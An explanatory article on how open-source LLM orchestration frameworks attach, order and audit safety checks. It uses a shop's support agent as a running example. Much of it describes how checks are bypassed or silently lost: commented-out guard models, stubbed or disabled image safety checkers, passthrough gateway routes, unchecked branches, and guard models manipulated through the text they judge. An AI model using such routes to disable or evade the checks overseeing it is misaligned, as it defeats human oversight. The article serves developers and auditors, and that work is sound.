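# Open-source LLM orchestration frameworks: how safety checks are added, removed, dropped and audited

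## What an orchestration framework does

A large language model takes in text and returns text. By itself it cannot read a company's current refund policy, send an email or recall what a customer wrote yesterday, so a developer has to add other software to make a working product. An orchestration framework is a software library or runtime that supplies much of this software ready-made, connecting model calls, document search, tools and filters into one application. LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, Haystack and CrewAI are well-known examples. All five are open source, so anyone may read, change and share the code.

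A safety check, which many products call a guardrail, is a component that inspects, changes or blocks inputs, outputs or tool calls. Most safety checks in these applications are ordinary components. A developer adds one by putting it in a list or connecting it to other components, and can move, replace or delete it just as easily. Its effect therefore depends a good deal on the software around it.

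### What an application needs besides the model

For example, a shop may want an assistant for customer support. A customer writes that her parcel is late and asks for a refund. The shop's refund rules are on its help pages, which may not have been in the model's training data. A retriever, the component that finds documents for the model, searches the help pages for passages about late parcels and adds them to the model's input alongside the customer's question.

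The delivery status is in the shop's database. To give the model access to it, the developer writes an ordinary function that takes an order number and returns the status, and gives the model a description of that function. The model can then respond with a tool call, which is a request that the application run the function with certain arguments. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer for the customer. A model that can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next in such a loop is called an agent.

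The loop needs some supporting features. In the simplest arrangement, the model keeps nothing between calls, so the application has to store the conversation (its state) and resend it each time. Network calls sometimes fail, and the application should retry them, preferably without repeating completed actions such as sending an email. To reduce waiting, many applications use streaming, which sends the answer piece by piece while the model is still generating it. To investigate a problem, the developer will want a trace, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and checks in one run.

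Some developers write all of this by hand, but frameworks provide it ready-made. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026), a study of 409 fixed bugs, sorts what frameworks provide into five layers. The orchestration layer defines the agents and tasks and the order in which they run. The intelligence layer contains the models, the prompts and the adapters that translate between a model's format and the framework's. The knowledge layer contains memory and retrievers, the action layer contains tools and code execution, and the infrastructure layer runs the loop and monitors it. A component is any replaceable part, such as a model connector, a retriever or a filter. A pipeline is an application's components together with the connections that pass data between them.

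### Kinds of framework

In a pipeline library, the developer specifies in advance which component passes data to which. In Haystack, a pipeline library from the Berlin company deepset, the developer creates an empty pipeline, adds components, connects the output of one to the input of another, and runs the pipeline, as deepset's *Pipelines* explains. The connections can branch and loop, and a component receives only the data that the developer has routed to it. When the developer connects two components, Haystack verifies that both exist and that the output and input types match. These tests concern the form of the data, so a pipeline without any filter can pass them. Haystack can also save a pipeline as YAML, a plain text format for settings, so a reader can see the components and connections in one file. LlamaIndex, another pipeline library, focuses mainly on document search.

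In an agent runtime, the model picks the next step during the run, while the runtime executes the loop and stores the state. LangGraph is an agent runtime that lets a developer combine hand-coded and model-driven steps in the same graph. According to LangChain's *LangGraph overview*, an agent can resume after a failure from where it stopped, and a person can inspect and modify its state at any point. The company's LangChain framework is a more convenient layer on top of LangGraph. CrewAI organises several agents into a team with roles.

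The OpenAI Agents SDK is a smaller runtime. OpenAI lists its building blocks as agents, guardrails and handoffs. A handoff transfers a task from one agent to another within the same run. Willison's *OpenAI Agents SDK* reproduces an example in which a triage agent can pass a customer on to a billing agent or a refund agent. OpenAI describes the SDK as compatible with more than 100 models besides its own.

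Three other kinds of software do part of the same job. Langflow is a visual builder where developers place components on a canvas and draw connections between them. LiteLLM can serve as a gateway, a separate server through which an organisation's applications send their model calls. NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia, is a library of safety checks that developers can put around a model.

The labels for these tools are loose. In *Agent Frameworks, Runtimes, and Harnesses*, LangChain's co-founder Chase (2025) distinguishes frameworks, which provide convenient abstractions, from runtimes, which keep agents running in production, and harnesses, which come with prompts and tools already chosen. He concedes that "the lines are blurry" and that LangGraph is probably both a runtime and a framework. He also counts LlamaIndex as an agent framework. Haystack, a pipeline library, has also moved towards agents.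 Version 3.0, released in 2026, gave it a more capable agent, with points for human approval and a trace of each step (deepset, *Haystack 3.0.0*). For a given application, knowing which program runs the loop, and on whose computer, is more useful than knowing the product's label.

Where the loop runs can differ even between products of one company. According to OpenAI, a shop that uses its Agents SDK keeps the tools, stored state and approval decisions on its own server, and the SDK runs the loop there. OpenAI also sells an Agents API, which it says runs the loop inside its managed service, though some of the tools can still be functions in the shop's application. With the API, the shop has less to build and less code of its own to inspect.

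### Licences and use

The frameworks' licences are permissive. LangChain uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the code for almost any purpose, and so does CrewAI, according to the package index pt-edge (2026). OpenAI's library has the same licence, according to *OpenAI Agents SDK* by the developer pablordoricaw. Haystack uses the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Real Python, *Haystack*). An open library can still depend in practice on closed products. For example, LangSmith, the tracing platform that LangChain recommends to its users, is closed source.

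Use is harder to measure. In early November 2026, pepy.tech's *langchain* page showed 159,024,400 downloads of the package in thirty days from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A year earlier, LangChain had put combined downloads of its two main packages, langchain and langgraph, at 90 million a month. The pepy.tech count includes downloads by automated test systems, which may install the same package many times a day, and the total doesn't show how many applications serve real customers.

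The same page also lists downloads by version. Over the preceding quarter, no version of langchain accounted for more than 2.8 percent of downloads, and version 0.1.11, from a line that began in January 2024, still made up 1.8 percent. A statement about how LangChain treats a safety check is therefore incomplete without a version number, and many installations are probably running code that the current documentation no longer describes.

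### Why the parts are interchangeable

Model providers accept different parameters and return messages in different formats. An application written directly for one provider's format needs changes in many places before it can use another's. Frameworks solve this with a shared interface, a fixed set of functions and message types that every connector of a given type must provide. LangChain, for instance, requires all chat models to implement an interface called BaseChatModel. Each provider's connector translates between the interface and that provider's format, so the rest of the application deals only with the interface.

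In pseudocode, the shop's assistant might look like this:

```
model     = connect("provider-a/model-x")    # edit this line to change the model
retriever = search(help_pages)
tools     = [look_up_order, send_email]
agent     = create_agent(model, retriever, tools)
```

To move to another company's model, the developer edits the first line and leaves the retriever, the tools and the loop unchanged. Avoiding dependence on a single provider is one of the main reasons to use a framework, and LangChain's *Philosophy*, a page on the project's aims and history, lists standardising model inputs and outputs as a core focus. *Build agents faster, your way*, part of the company's advertising, promises that developers can swap models, tools and databases "without rewriting your application", and claims more than 1,000 integrations. LlamaIndex takes a similar approach, with separate packages on PyPI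 for different model providers, document readers and tools, and a developer installs the ones the application needs.

A shared interface specifies the form of what passes between components, but not what the components do with it. Two models behind the same interface may refuse different requests, or call a tool in different circumstances, and the program will run without raising an error in either case.

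Filters are even more interchangeable, because they can be added or removed as well as swapped. A filter that receives a message and returns a message fits between any two steps that exchange messages, and those steps still fit together after someone removes it. An application stops immediately if its model is missing, but it keeps working without such a filter and often runs slightly faster.

### From libraries to runtimes

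The first frameworks controlled very little. LangChain appeared in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. Its two main elements were a common way to call models and "chains", which were predetermined sequences such as a search followed by a model call. Zhang and colleagues describe this early generation as stateless intermediaries, meaning that the libraries passed data along without keeping it. Developers managed the conversation and any longer workflow in their own code.

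According to LangChain, the first general-purpose agents arrived in December 2022. The model wrote out its tool calls as structured text, which the library parsed. Providers later built tool calling into their own interfaces, and LangChain switched to using those. The larger change came in February 2024 with LangGraph, which the company wrote because developers wanted control over the exact flow of an agent and LangChain had no low-level layer for this. In October 2025, LangChain 1.0 replaced all the old chains and agents with a single agent design that runs on LangGraph. The old ones remain available in a separate package for developers who do not want to migrate.

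The move from libraries to runtimes changed how safety checks are called. In a program built on an early library, the developer's own code typically called the filter, on a line that was easy to find. In a runtime, the developer registers the filter at a hook, a fixed point in the framework's execution where the developer's own code can run, and the framework calls the filter when the run reaches that point. LangChain packages sets of hooks as middleware, which the developer passes to an agent as items in a list. Developers then don't have to remember to call the filter in every branch of their code, but the filter runs only if the framework's own logic reaches the hook and passes it the right data. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that the correctness of such a system becomes tightly coupled to the framework's coordination logic.

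### Three places where safety behaviour comes from

When the shop's assistant refuses to do something harmful, the refusal may come from the model, the company hosting it, or the shop's own application.

Model developers train their models to refuse certain requests. This behaviour is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so a shop cannot remove it by editing its pipeline. The shop can still lose the behaviour by connecting a different model.

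The provider, meaning the company that runs the model on its servers, may check incoming requests and outgoing answers and block some of them. The shop sees the results of these checks but generally not their code. If the shop downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, there is no outside provider to run these checks, so the shop goes without them unless it builds a substitute.

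The third source is checks in the application, which are the only ones that are components of the pipeline. They exist partly because neither the model's developer nor the provider knows the shop's business. A rule that staff must approve every email to a customer, for example, makes sense only to someone who knows which function sends email. The shop can read, reorder and test these checks, and it can also break them. Changing the model line in the pseudocode above leaves them all in place but may replace everything that came from the other two sources. Counting the checks in a pipeline is therefore a poor way to estimate how much of the application's safe behaviour would survive the change.

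### The customer-support example

The shop's assistant will serve as the example from here on. It has a retriever for the help pages, one model, an order-lookup tool, an email tool and four safety checks:

```
checks = [
    input_filter(banned_words),
    redact_personal_data(),
    human_approval(before = send_email),
    guard_model(on = final_answer),
]
```

The list closely follows a pattern for layered protection in LangChain's *Guardrails*. The input filter checks the customer's message for banned words and, if it finds one, ends the run with a fixed refusal before the message reaches the model. The redaction check looks for personal data such as card numbers. LangChain's version can replace the data with a marker or a code computed from the original, mask all but the last digits, or stop with an error. Human approval pauses the agent when the model requests an email, until a member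 of staff decides whether to send it.

The last check is a guard model, a language model or classifier used as a safety check. In LangChain's sample code, a second, smaller model receives the finished answer and is told to reply only SAFE or UNSAFE. If it replies UNSAFE, the code replaces the answer with a refusal. According to LangChain, fixed rules are fast, cheap and predictable but may miss subtle violations, while models catch more of these but are slower and more expensive. The example therefore uses both, and between them a person reviews the one action that the shop cannot undo.

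Suppose the guard model's server does not respond. The application can fail open, sending the customer the unchecked answer, or fail closed, withholding it. Either may be defensible for a shop, provided that someone chose it deliberately. A silent drop, in which a configured safety check or setting stops having any effect and no error appears, is harder to notice. The four lines would still be in the shop's code and customers would still get their answers, but one of the checks would have no effect.

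## Where safety checks attach and what each one sees

A safety check can evaluate only the text it receives, which depends on where the developer attached it. The four checks in the shop's assistant all run in the agent's loop. A developer can also make a check a node in a pipeline, build it into the client (the library object an application uses to call a model provider), or run it on a separate server. The position also affects what the check can do and how it can be bypassed.

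### A node in the pipeline

deepset's *LLMMessagesRouter* describes a Haystack component that sends messages to a guard model and then forwards them to one of several outputs, depending on the guard model's reply. The example uses Llama Guard 4, one of Meta's models for classifying content. The developer supplies a list of output names and a list of text patterns, and the first pattern that matches the reply determines the output.

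```
retriever -> prompt builder -> router --safe---> model
                                      --unsafe-> returned to the application
```

The router comes after the prompt builder, which combines the retrieved documents with the user's question, so the guard model receives both. If someone had tampered with one of the shop's help pages, the altered text would at least pass through the check. If the router came before the prompt builder, the guard model would receive only the question.

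The router can hold messages back, but it does not rewrite them. It also never receives the model's answer, so checking the answer would require a second router after the model. If the guard model's reply matches neither pattern, the messages go to an output called "unmatched". The example leaves this output unconnected, and the model does not run. The order of the patterns also matters because the word "unsafe" contains "safe", so a developer who listed "safe" first could send unsafe messages to the model.

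Anyone who can edit the pipeline can alter the check. Connecting the prompt builder directly to the model bypasses the router, and the types still match. Model calls elsewhere in the application don't pass through the router. Langflow, a visual builder, offers a similar arrangement on a canvas. Langflow says its guardrail component has a Pass output and a Fail output, and that the Fail output includes a reason for the block.

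### Middleware around the agent loop

An agent may call its model many times for one request, and middleware lets a developer attach checks at several points in this loop. LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists six of these points, called hooks. In the table below, "system prompt" means the developer's standing instructions to the model.

| Hook | When it runs | What a check there can read |
|---|---|---|
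| `before_agent` | once, at the start | the conversation so far |
| `before_model` | before each model call | the stored conversation, including earlier tool results |
| `wrap_model_call` | around each model call | the whole request, with system prompt and tools, then the response |
| `after_model` | after each model response | the new response, including any tool calls |
| `wrap_tool_call` | around each tool call | the tool's name and arguments, then its result |
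| `after_agent` | once, at the end | the finished conversation |

The "before" and "after" hooks run as separate steps. Each receives the agent's stored state and can return changes to it, such as a new message. It can also make the runtime jump to the end of the run, to the tools or back to the model. The "wrap" hooks instead receive the call itself and a function that carries it out, which the middleware can use once, several times or not at all.

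A wrap hook blocks a call by not running it. In a sample from *Guardrails & DLP*, a guide by CopilotKit, whose software connects agents to web pages, the middleware checks each tool call against a policy. If the policy forbids the call, the middleware skips the tool and returns "This action is not permitted." as the tool's result. The model then receives the refusal and can explain it to the user.

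A LangChain hook can use a jump to end the run only if the developer declares this when defining the hook. CopilotKit warns that without the declaration, LangChain ignores the jump and raises no error. A safety check missing the declaration would detect a violation, but the run would continue.

What a check reads depends on its own code as well as the hook's position. LangChain's sample input filter runs at `before_agent` and reads the first message in the conversation. If the shop stores conversations and reuses them, the filter will reread the customer's opening message on every later turn and never read the new one. CopilotKit's sample avoids this problem by searching backwards for the latest user message.

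A similar gap exists between `before_model` and `wrap_model_call`. The wrap hooks run later, and LangChain's own examples use them to add text to the system prompt. If the shop's retriever added help pages this way, the pages would bypass a filter at `before_model` and reach the model.

The shop's developers control the list of middleware, which is in the application's code. But each entry can rewrite what the others receive, so installing third-party middleware can change what a check does even if nobody edits the check. Model calls outside the loop bypass middleware. If the order-lookup function called a model to summarise a delivery record, the hooks would cover the function's arguments and result, but not that inner call.

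### The order of stacked middleware

When an agent has several middleware entries, LangChain's current documentation gives three rules. The "before" hooks run from first to last in the list, the "after" hooks run from last to first, and the "wrap" hooks nest, with the first entry outermost. For a list of three entries A, B and C, a model call proceeds like this:

```
before_model:      A, then B, then C
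wrap_model_call:   A( B( C( model ) ) )
after_model:       C, then B, then A
```

LangChain's *Agent Architecture*, the company's original explanation of the design, compares this to web server middleware, where a request passes inwards through the layers and the response passes back out in reverse order. The reversal is easy to forget when reading a list from top to bottom.

Suppose the shop wants both to redact card numbers and to have a guard model read every message to and from the main model. It gives each check a `before_model` and an `after_model` hook. What the guard model reads then depends on the list:

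| Order in the list | Guard model reads, on the way in | Guard model reads, on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| redaction, guard | redacted text | original text |
| guard, redaction | original text | redacted text |
| input redaction, guard, output redaction | redacted text | redacted text |

Both two-entry lists treat inputs and responses differently. If the guard model runs on another company's servers, the first list keeps the customer's card number from that company but passes on any card number in the main model's response. The third list prevents this by splitting redaction into two entries, but the guard model then has less information to check because it receives only redacted text. If the assistant gave one customer another customer's email address, the guard model would receive a marker in place of the address and might not flag the response.

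The order of the list matters only between checks on the same kind of hook. In the shop's actual list, the guard model runs at `after_agent`, when every `after_model` hook has finished, so it reads the text left by output redaction whichever of the two is listed first.

Wrap hooks are nested, so an outer middleware that answers from a cache without continuing the call skips every wrap hook inside it. An outer middleware that retries a failed call reruns the inner wrap hooks on each attempt. Neither caching nor retrying repeats the `before_model` or `after_model` hooks.

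LangChain advises developers to "place critical middleware first in the list". The first entry receives incoming text before other middleware has altered it and outgoing text after all the others have finished. CopilotKit recommends the same position for guardrails used with its own middleware, which adds tools from the user's browser to the model request. This position is sound for filtering text, but a wrap hook meant to approve the list of tools would have to come after CopilotKit's middleware, because otherwise it would run before the browser's tools were added. According to CopilotKit, the order of the middleware list is the only way to control which runs first, because a middleware cannot declare that it has to run before another.

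### One request through the support agent

A customer writes that order 4417 is late, includes her card number, and asks for a refund and a confirmation by email. The agent needs three model calls and two tool calls to handle her request.

| Step | What happens | Hooks that run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The run starts | `before_agent` |
| 2 | The model asks for the order's status | `before_model`, `wrap_model_call`, `after_model` |
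| 3 | The application looks up the order | `wrap_tool_call` |
| 4 | The model asks to send an email | `before_model`, `wrap_model_call`, `after_model` |
| 5 | The application sends the email | `wrap_tool_call` |
| 6 | The model writes its answer | `before_model`, `wrap_model_call`, `after_model` |
| 7 | The run ends | `after_agent` |

A middleware that used every hook would run thirteen times: once before the agent, three times before the model, three times around the model calls, three times after the model, twice around tools and once after the agent.

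The shop's checks use only some of these. The input filter runs in step 1, when the only new text is the customer's message, so it never reads the result of the order lookup. Redaction runs before each model call. It replaces the card number with a marker in step 2 and finds that marker in steps 4 and 6. Its settings determine whether it also covers tool results and the model's output. Human approval pauses the run between steps 4 and 5.

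The guard model runs in step 7, two steps after the email is sent. It can replace the answer on the customer's screen but can't change or recall the email, so the customer may read both the email and the replacement answer. Before the email is sent, only the member of staff who approves it checks its content. To have the guard model check emails too, the shop would have to attach it around the email tool, where the recipient and text are available as arguments. This would add one guard-model call in step 5.

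If the input filter finds a banned word in step 1, the run skips all the model and tool calls and jumps to the first `after_agent` hook, or to the end if there is no such hook. The guard model therefore still checks the shop's own fixed refusal, and the shop pays for that call.

### NeMo Guardrails, around a chain or inside the loop

NeMo Guardrails, whose checks are called "rails", connects to LangChain in two ways. The same rules can have very different effects depending on where they attach.

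In the older style, a developer can wrap safety checks, called rails, around the model alone, some of the steps or the whole chain, as NVIDIA's *RunnableRails* explains. The rails check only the text that enters and leaves the part they wrap. If they wrap a whole document-search chain, they check the user's question and the final answer but not the retrieved passages. If they wrap only the model, the input they check is the assembled prompt, which includes the passages. In code, the difference can be a single pair of parentheses, which NVIDIA calls essential.

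Wrapping can also leave parts of an application unchecked. One of NVIDIA's examples routes each question to one of three branches by topic. Two branches have guardrails, while the third, which handles questions that mention LangChain, has none. This may be deliberate in a demonstration, but the same pattern in a real application would let users avoid the checks by including a particular word in their question.

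The newer style is middleware. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, it runs the input rails before every model call and the output rails after every response, including responses that only request a tool. If an input rail blocks, the middleware skips the model call and ends the run. If an output rail blocks, the middleware replaces the response with a policy message that contains no tool calls, and the loop stops because it has none to execute.

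For the support request, this makes six checks, compared with two when rails wrap the whole agent. But the middleware's rails evaluate only the `content` field of a message, and a model puts the arguments of a tool call in a different field. In step 4, the text of the email is in those arguments, so the rails do not check it. NVIDIA gives the example of an email whose body contains a social security number. Tool results do not go through the input rails either, and the customer writes nothing new between the first and third model calls, so the second and third input checks have no new outside text to inspect.

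The middleware can also block harmless steps. A response that only requests a tool often has an empty `content` field, and NVIDIA warns that some LLM-based output rails may flag the empty text as a violation. Turning the output rails off avoids this, but NVIDIA notes that it also removes the check on answers that draw on tool results. A developer who needs tool calls checked would do better to add a separate check at `wrap_tool_call`.

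### A replacement for the model client

OpenAI Guardrails attaches checks to the client. In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the developer replaces the usual client object with one that has the same functions but also runs checks on each call. A JSON settings file lists the checks in up to three stages. Preflight checks run before the model call, input checks run at the same time as the call, and output checks run on what the model generates. When a check finds a violation, the client raises an exception for the application to handle.

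Running the input checks in parallel with the model saves time, but the model has already received the text by the time they finish. The checks can still stop the answer from reaching the user, but they cannot keep a card number from the model provider. OpenAI therefore lists masking personal data as a preflight task and detecting jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) as an input task.

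A blocked message can also reappear in the next request, because the application resends the conversation with each call, including any message it stored before the check finished. OpenAI therefore advises developers to add messages to the history only after the checks have passed.

The client handles only calls to the model, so it isn't involved when the shop's application runs its email function between two calls. OpenAI offers a replacement agent for its Agents SDK that fills part of this gap. It checks for prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside text for the model to follow) before and after each tool call, so this check runs four times in the support request. The other checks run only where text enters or leaves the agent.

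Anyone who can edit the JSON file can change the checks, and a developer can drop them all by going back to the ordinary client. A large application may create clients in several places, and any ordinary client among them bypasses the checks. An auditor can search the code for these clients.

### A gateway or a separate service

A gateway moves the checks out of each application, so one team can maintain them for a whole organisation, whatever framework or programming language the applications use.

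In LiteLLM, an administrator defines the checks in a configuration file and gives each one a mode. *Guardrails - Quick Start* lists four modes. A `pre_call` check runs on the input before the model call, and a `post_call` check runs on the input and output afterwards. A `during_call` check runs alongside the model, and the gateway withholds the response until the check has finished. A `logging_only` check scans the logged text later and never blocks anything. Depending on the check, the gateway can reject a request with an error or mask part of the text. For many checks, administrators can also exclude system messages or tool results from the scan, though the model still receives them.

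The gateway handles the support request as three model calls. It can read the model's request to send an email, because that is part of a response, and the tool's result, when the application sends it back with the next call. The shop's server sends the email, so the gateway could stop it only by rejecting the response that contains the tool call. The gateway has no natural way to ask a member of the shop's staff first.

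The administrator can set a check to run on every request. Otherwise, it runs only when an application names it in the request or when the administrator has tied it to that application's key or model. Tying checks to keys or models requires the paid Enterprise version, as does preventing a team from turning checks on or off.

Traffic can avoid a gateway's checks in at least two ways. LiteLLM can forward requests to other services through pass-through endpoints, and according to LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints*, no checks run on these unless someone enables them. An application can also skip the gateway and call a provider directly. NeuralTrust's *LiteLLM*, a security vendor's guide to installing its own check in the gateway, says that such traffic bypasses the check. Operators can close this route with keys and network rules. If only the gateway holds the provider's key, a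 direct call will fail.

The TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator, which Red Hat developed with IBM Research, separates the checks further. *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes a service that stands between the user and the model and sends text to separate detector servers. Some detectors are classification models and others match text patterns. The service submits the user's input to the detectors named in the request. If one of them flags it, the user gets a warning and the input never reaches the model. Otherwise the model answers, and the service submits the answer to the detectors before passing it on. In Red Hat's sample, a detector receives only pieces of text and its own settings, with no indication of whether a sentence came from a customer or from a help page.

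According to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with FMS Guardrails*, deploying the service requires administrator rights on the cluster, the group of machines that runs it. This prevents application developers from defining the checks, but they may still be able to choose among them. An administrator can set up several preset routes, each with its own web address and list of detectors, and Red Hat's example includes a route called "passthrough" with an empty list. If the administrator leaves this route open, a developer can avoid every detector by changing one word in an address. Red Hat now classes the orchestrator as legacy and recommends a NeMo Guardrails server, which also sits between the user and the model.

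### Rules and guard models

All four kinds of attachment can use either a fixed rule or a guard model. LangChain compares the two without giving figures, but model calls can be counted for the support request. The agent itself makes three calls. A word filter adds none, and a guard model on the final answer adds one. NeMo's middleware adds six if both its input and output rails call a language model, for a total of nine. The same rails around the whole agent add two. Cost probably rises less than these counts suggest, because a guard model can be smaller than the main model and may read much less text.

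A guard model that runs before or after the main model delays the request by its full running time. One that runs alongside the main model adds only the time it keeps running after the main model finishes, but the shop pays for the main model's answer even when the guard model rejects the request. LiteLLM can return a record of each check with its duration, so a shop can measure the delay on its own traffic.

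Errors made by rule-based checks are easy to explain. LangChain's sample filter looks for banned words anywhere in a message, even inside longer words, so a ban on "hack" would also block a customer's message that mentions Hackney, in London. The sample rule for API keys, the secret strings that identify a caller to a service, matches "sk-" followed by 32 letters or digits. It would miss the keys in LiteLLM's own examples, which have only 22 characters after "sk-". Rules work well on data with a strict format. LangChain's detector for card numbers also tests the Luhn checksum, a calculation on the digits that about nine in ten random numbers fail, so it should rarely mistake a long order number for a card number.

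A guard model's errors are harder to foresee. Langflow warns that model-based checks can raise false alarms and miss violations, and advises against relying on them alone. LiteLLM reports that a strict prompt-attack filter can reject a harmless user message because of the long system prompt that some desktop applications send with it. Someone may also be able to manipulate a guard model through the text it judges. LangChain's sample pastes the assistant's answer directly into the guard model's instructions, so the model could take a sentence in that answer as an instruction to reply SAFE.

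Many developers will want both rules and guard models, and running the rules first saves money. Cloudera, a data-software company, sets such an order for its product in *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence*: word and pattern filters run first, then masking of personal data and the customer's own checks, and finally the guard models. In LangChain, a developer can get this effect for inputs by listing the rule before the guard model, since a rule that ends the run also prevents the guard model's call. For outputs, LangChain runs the same list in reverse, so the guard model reads every response first, including those the rule would have rejected at no charge, unless the developer adds the output rule as a separate entry after the guard model.

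## How safety checks are removed, and who is responsible

A guard model costs money on every request and keeps the customer waiting, so sooner or later someone at the shop may want to take it out. In Python, a hash sign at the start of the line is enough:

```
checks = [
    input_filter(banned_words),
    redact_personal_data(),
    human_approval(before = send_email),
    # guard_model(on = final_answer),
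]
```

Python now skips that line, and the assistant starts without an error. Somebody chose to remove this check, though bugs and upgrades can also remove one by accident.

### What a removal takes and what remains

A developer can also switch a check off without removing it from the list. LangChain's human-approval check takes a set of tool names, each marked `True` (ask a person first) or `False` (run the tool at once). If someone changes the entry for `send_email` to `False`, the assistant sends emails without asking, but the number of checks stays the same. LangChain's redaction check covers the model's answers only if the developer sets `apply_to_output=True`. The default is `False`, so deleting the argument turns that part of the check off. If the checks are in a settings file, as with LiteLLM's gateway, an administrator can remove one without opening the application's code.

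How much protection remains after a check is removed depends on the check. Without the guard model, the main model's training and the model provider's own checks should still stop some dangerous answers. They don't replace redaction, which is meant to keep card numbers from reaching the provider, or human approval, since a model that never writes anything offensive can still email the wrong customer.

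Developers have other ordinary reasons for removing a check besides cost and delay. A developer who is debugging may need to see what the model wrote before a filter replaced it. Some checks raise too many false alarms or are used in applications they weren't designed for. Image generation provides an early example of most of these reasons.

### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion is an image generator whose weights anyone can download. In 2022, many developers ran it with Diffusers, an open library from Hugging Face. By default, Diffusers ran a second model, the safety checker, on each finished image to look for sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe content. Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker*, part of a programming book, warns that false alarms could produce completely black images, and suggests turning the checker off temporarily during testing.

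Users reported some odd false alarms. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a member of the forum for fast.ai, a machine-learning course, says the checker flagged one of the images generated from a prompt for a toy flying a plane. In *NSFW for chest xrays*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, a user reports that the checker mistook medical images for "not safe for work" content. Another participant had the same trouble with a sample prompt about an astronaut riding a horse. One person replied that the checker was "not great" and advised switching it off.

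People removed the check in several ways. The user with the toy edited the library's installed file, which would have disabled the check for every program using that copy. A participant in the X-ray discussion replaced the checker with a function that returned each image with the verdict `False`, meaning it had found nothing. From version 0.5.1, a developer could write `safety_checker=None` when loading the model. *Lesson 9 official topic*, a fast.ai forum thread, announced this the day after the release. The post said the option was for experiments and research, and asked readers not to use it in anything facing the public, which might breach the model's licence. Diffusers could not detect whether it was running in a classroom or on a public website, so compliance depended on the reader.

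The official option at least leaves a more accurate record than the home-made function. Without a checker, Diffusers still returns the image but sets the result's `nsfw_content_detected` field to `None`, as in the output posted in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*. The home-made function sets the field to `False` for every image, so its results look the same as those from a working checker that found no problem.

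The checker's absence became normal in later models. On 24 November 2022, patrickvonplaten made a small change to the Stable Diffusion 2 files to stop the library's warning about the checker from appearing (*Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, 2022). The Diffusers pipeline for SDXL, a later model in the series, does not include the earlier checker, according to a reply in *SDXL Safety Checker*. Some users wanted it back. In the older pipelines the checker was replaceable, so users who noticed it was missing could easily restore it by loading it separately and passing it in. One user reported that this worked on a model someone else had fine-tuned.

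### Parameters with "dangerous" in the name

Some frameworks make developers accept a risk explicitly. *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool* (Yurtsev, March 2024) gave LangChain's tools for sending web requests an `allow_dangerous_requests` parameter, which is off by default. Yurtsev was unsure whether it was necessary, since the documentation already described the tools as dangerous. *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl* (Yurtsev) later added `allow_dangerous_code` to agents that execute Python, so that developers could not overlook what these agents do. LangChain also has `allow_dangerous_deserialization` for loading Python pickle files, which can run hidden code when opened.

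These parameters do block operations. Lee, in *add allow_dangerous_requests for OpenAPI toolkits*, found that one group of tools could no longer send requests because LangChain's own code did not pass the new parameter on. The pickle parameter similarly broke existing code that loaded certain models as part of a chain, according to LangChain's *Allow passing `allow_dangerous_deserialization` when loading LLM chain*. A developer whose program has just stopped working will be tempted to set the parameter to `True` without investigating further.

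After that, the parameter offers no further protection. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to limit permissions, use read-only credentials and run risky code in a sandbox, such as a container that isolates it from the rest of the machine, but setting `allow_dangerous_code=True` does not check that anyone has done so. In Langroid, another framework, the `full_eval` parameter controls an actual restriction. Langroid's *Code injection protection* explains that when `full_eval` is off, the framework analyses each data-processing expression and permits only approved operations. Developers can turn `full_eval` on in environments they trust.

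Software built on top of a framework can also keep users from choosing whether to allow dangerous code. Langflow's *LangChain CSV Agent RCE Fix*, an advisory on a critical flaw that let attackers run code remotely, describes the fix as adding an `allow_dangerous_code` parameter. Before that, Langflow users who added the component presumably had no such setting.

These parameters all concern capabilities that a developer adds to an application. LangChain has no equivalent for removing protections, so a developer can give an agent an empty list of checks without having to set something like `allow_no_checks=True`. A colleague who reviews the shop's code after the deletion will find no warning in it, although the version history should show the deleted line. `safety_checker=None` was better in this respect because the developer had to state in the code that there was no checker.

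### What a framework's authors can promise

LangChain presents the developer's "full control" over filtering and safety checks as an advantage of its custom guardrails. The X-ray case supports this, since a compulsory filter would have made the library useless for that work. Researchers also need to remove a check to measure its effect. Linux Foundation Europe, which represents open-source developers, makes a broader case in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, stressing the value of open source to research, innovation and economic growth.

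The opposing concern is that developers of open software lose control over its use. *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024), by the law firm Orrick, describes a dispute over this in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Some participants argued that the law would stifle knowledge-sharing and innovation unless it exempted open-source models and systems. Others pointed to the security risks of distributing open models without restriction. Their objection applies less directly to frameworks, which do little without a model, but framework developers lose control in the same way. LangChain's developers can document and test a guard model and still not know whether a particular business has kept it.

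Making checks compulsory would not change this much. Anyone can edit open code, as the user with the toy did, and an edit inside an installed library is harder for colleagues to find than an argument in the application's code. A framework's maintainers can therefore make removals easier to see, but they cannot prevent them. They also choose the defaults, which probably matter more because many developers will never change them. Only someone who controls the running service, such as the model provider or a gateway administrator, can guarantee that a check runs.

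### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns most duties to "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its authority. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter, defines putting into service to include supplying a system for one's own use. A shop that builds its own assistant is therefore both provider and deployer, even though another company supplies the model.

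Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, involve a practice prohibited by Article 5, or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes the exemption as surprisingly limited and notes that it does not cover systems that interact directly with people. The exemption would not help the shop, because building an assistant with an open library does not make the assistant open source, and Article 50 would apply even if the shop published all its code.

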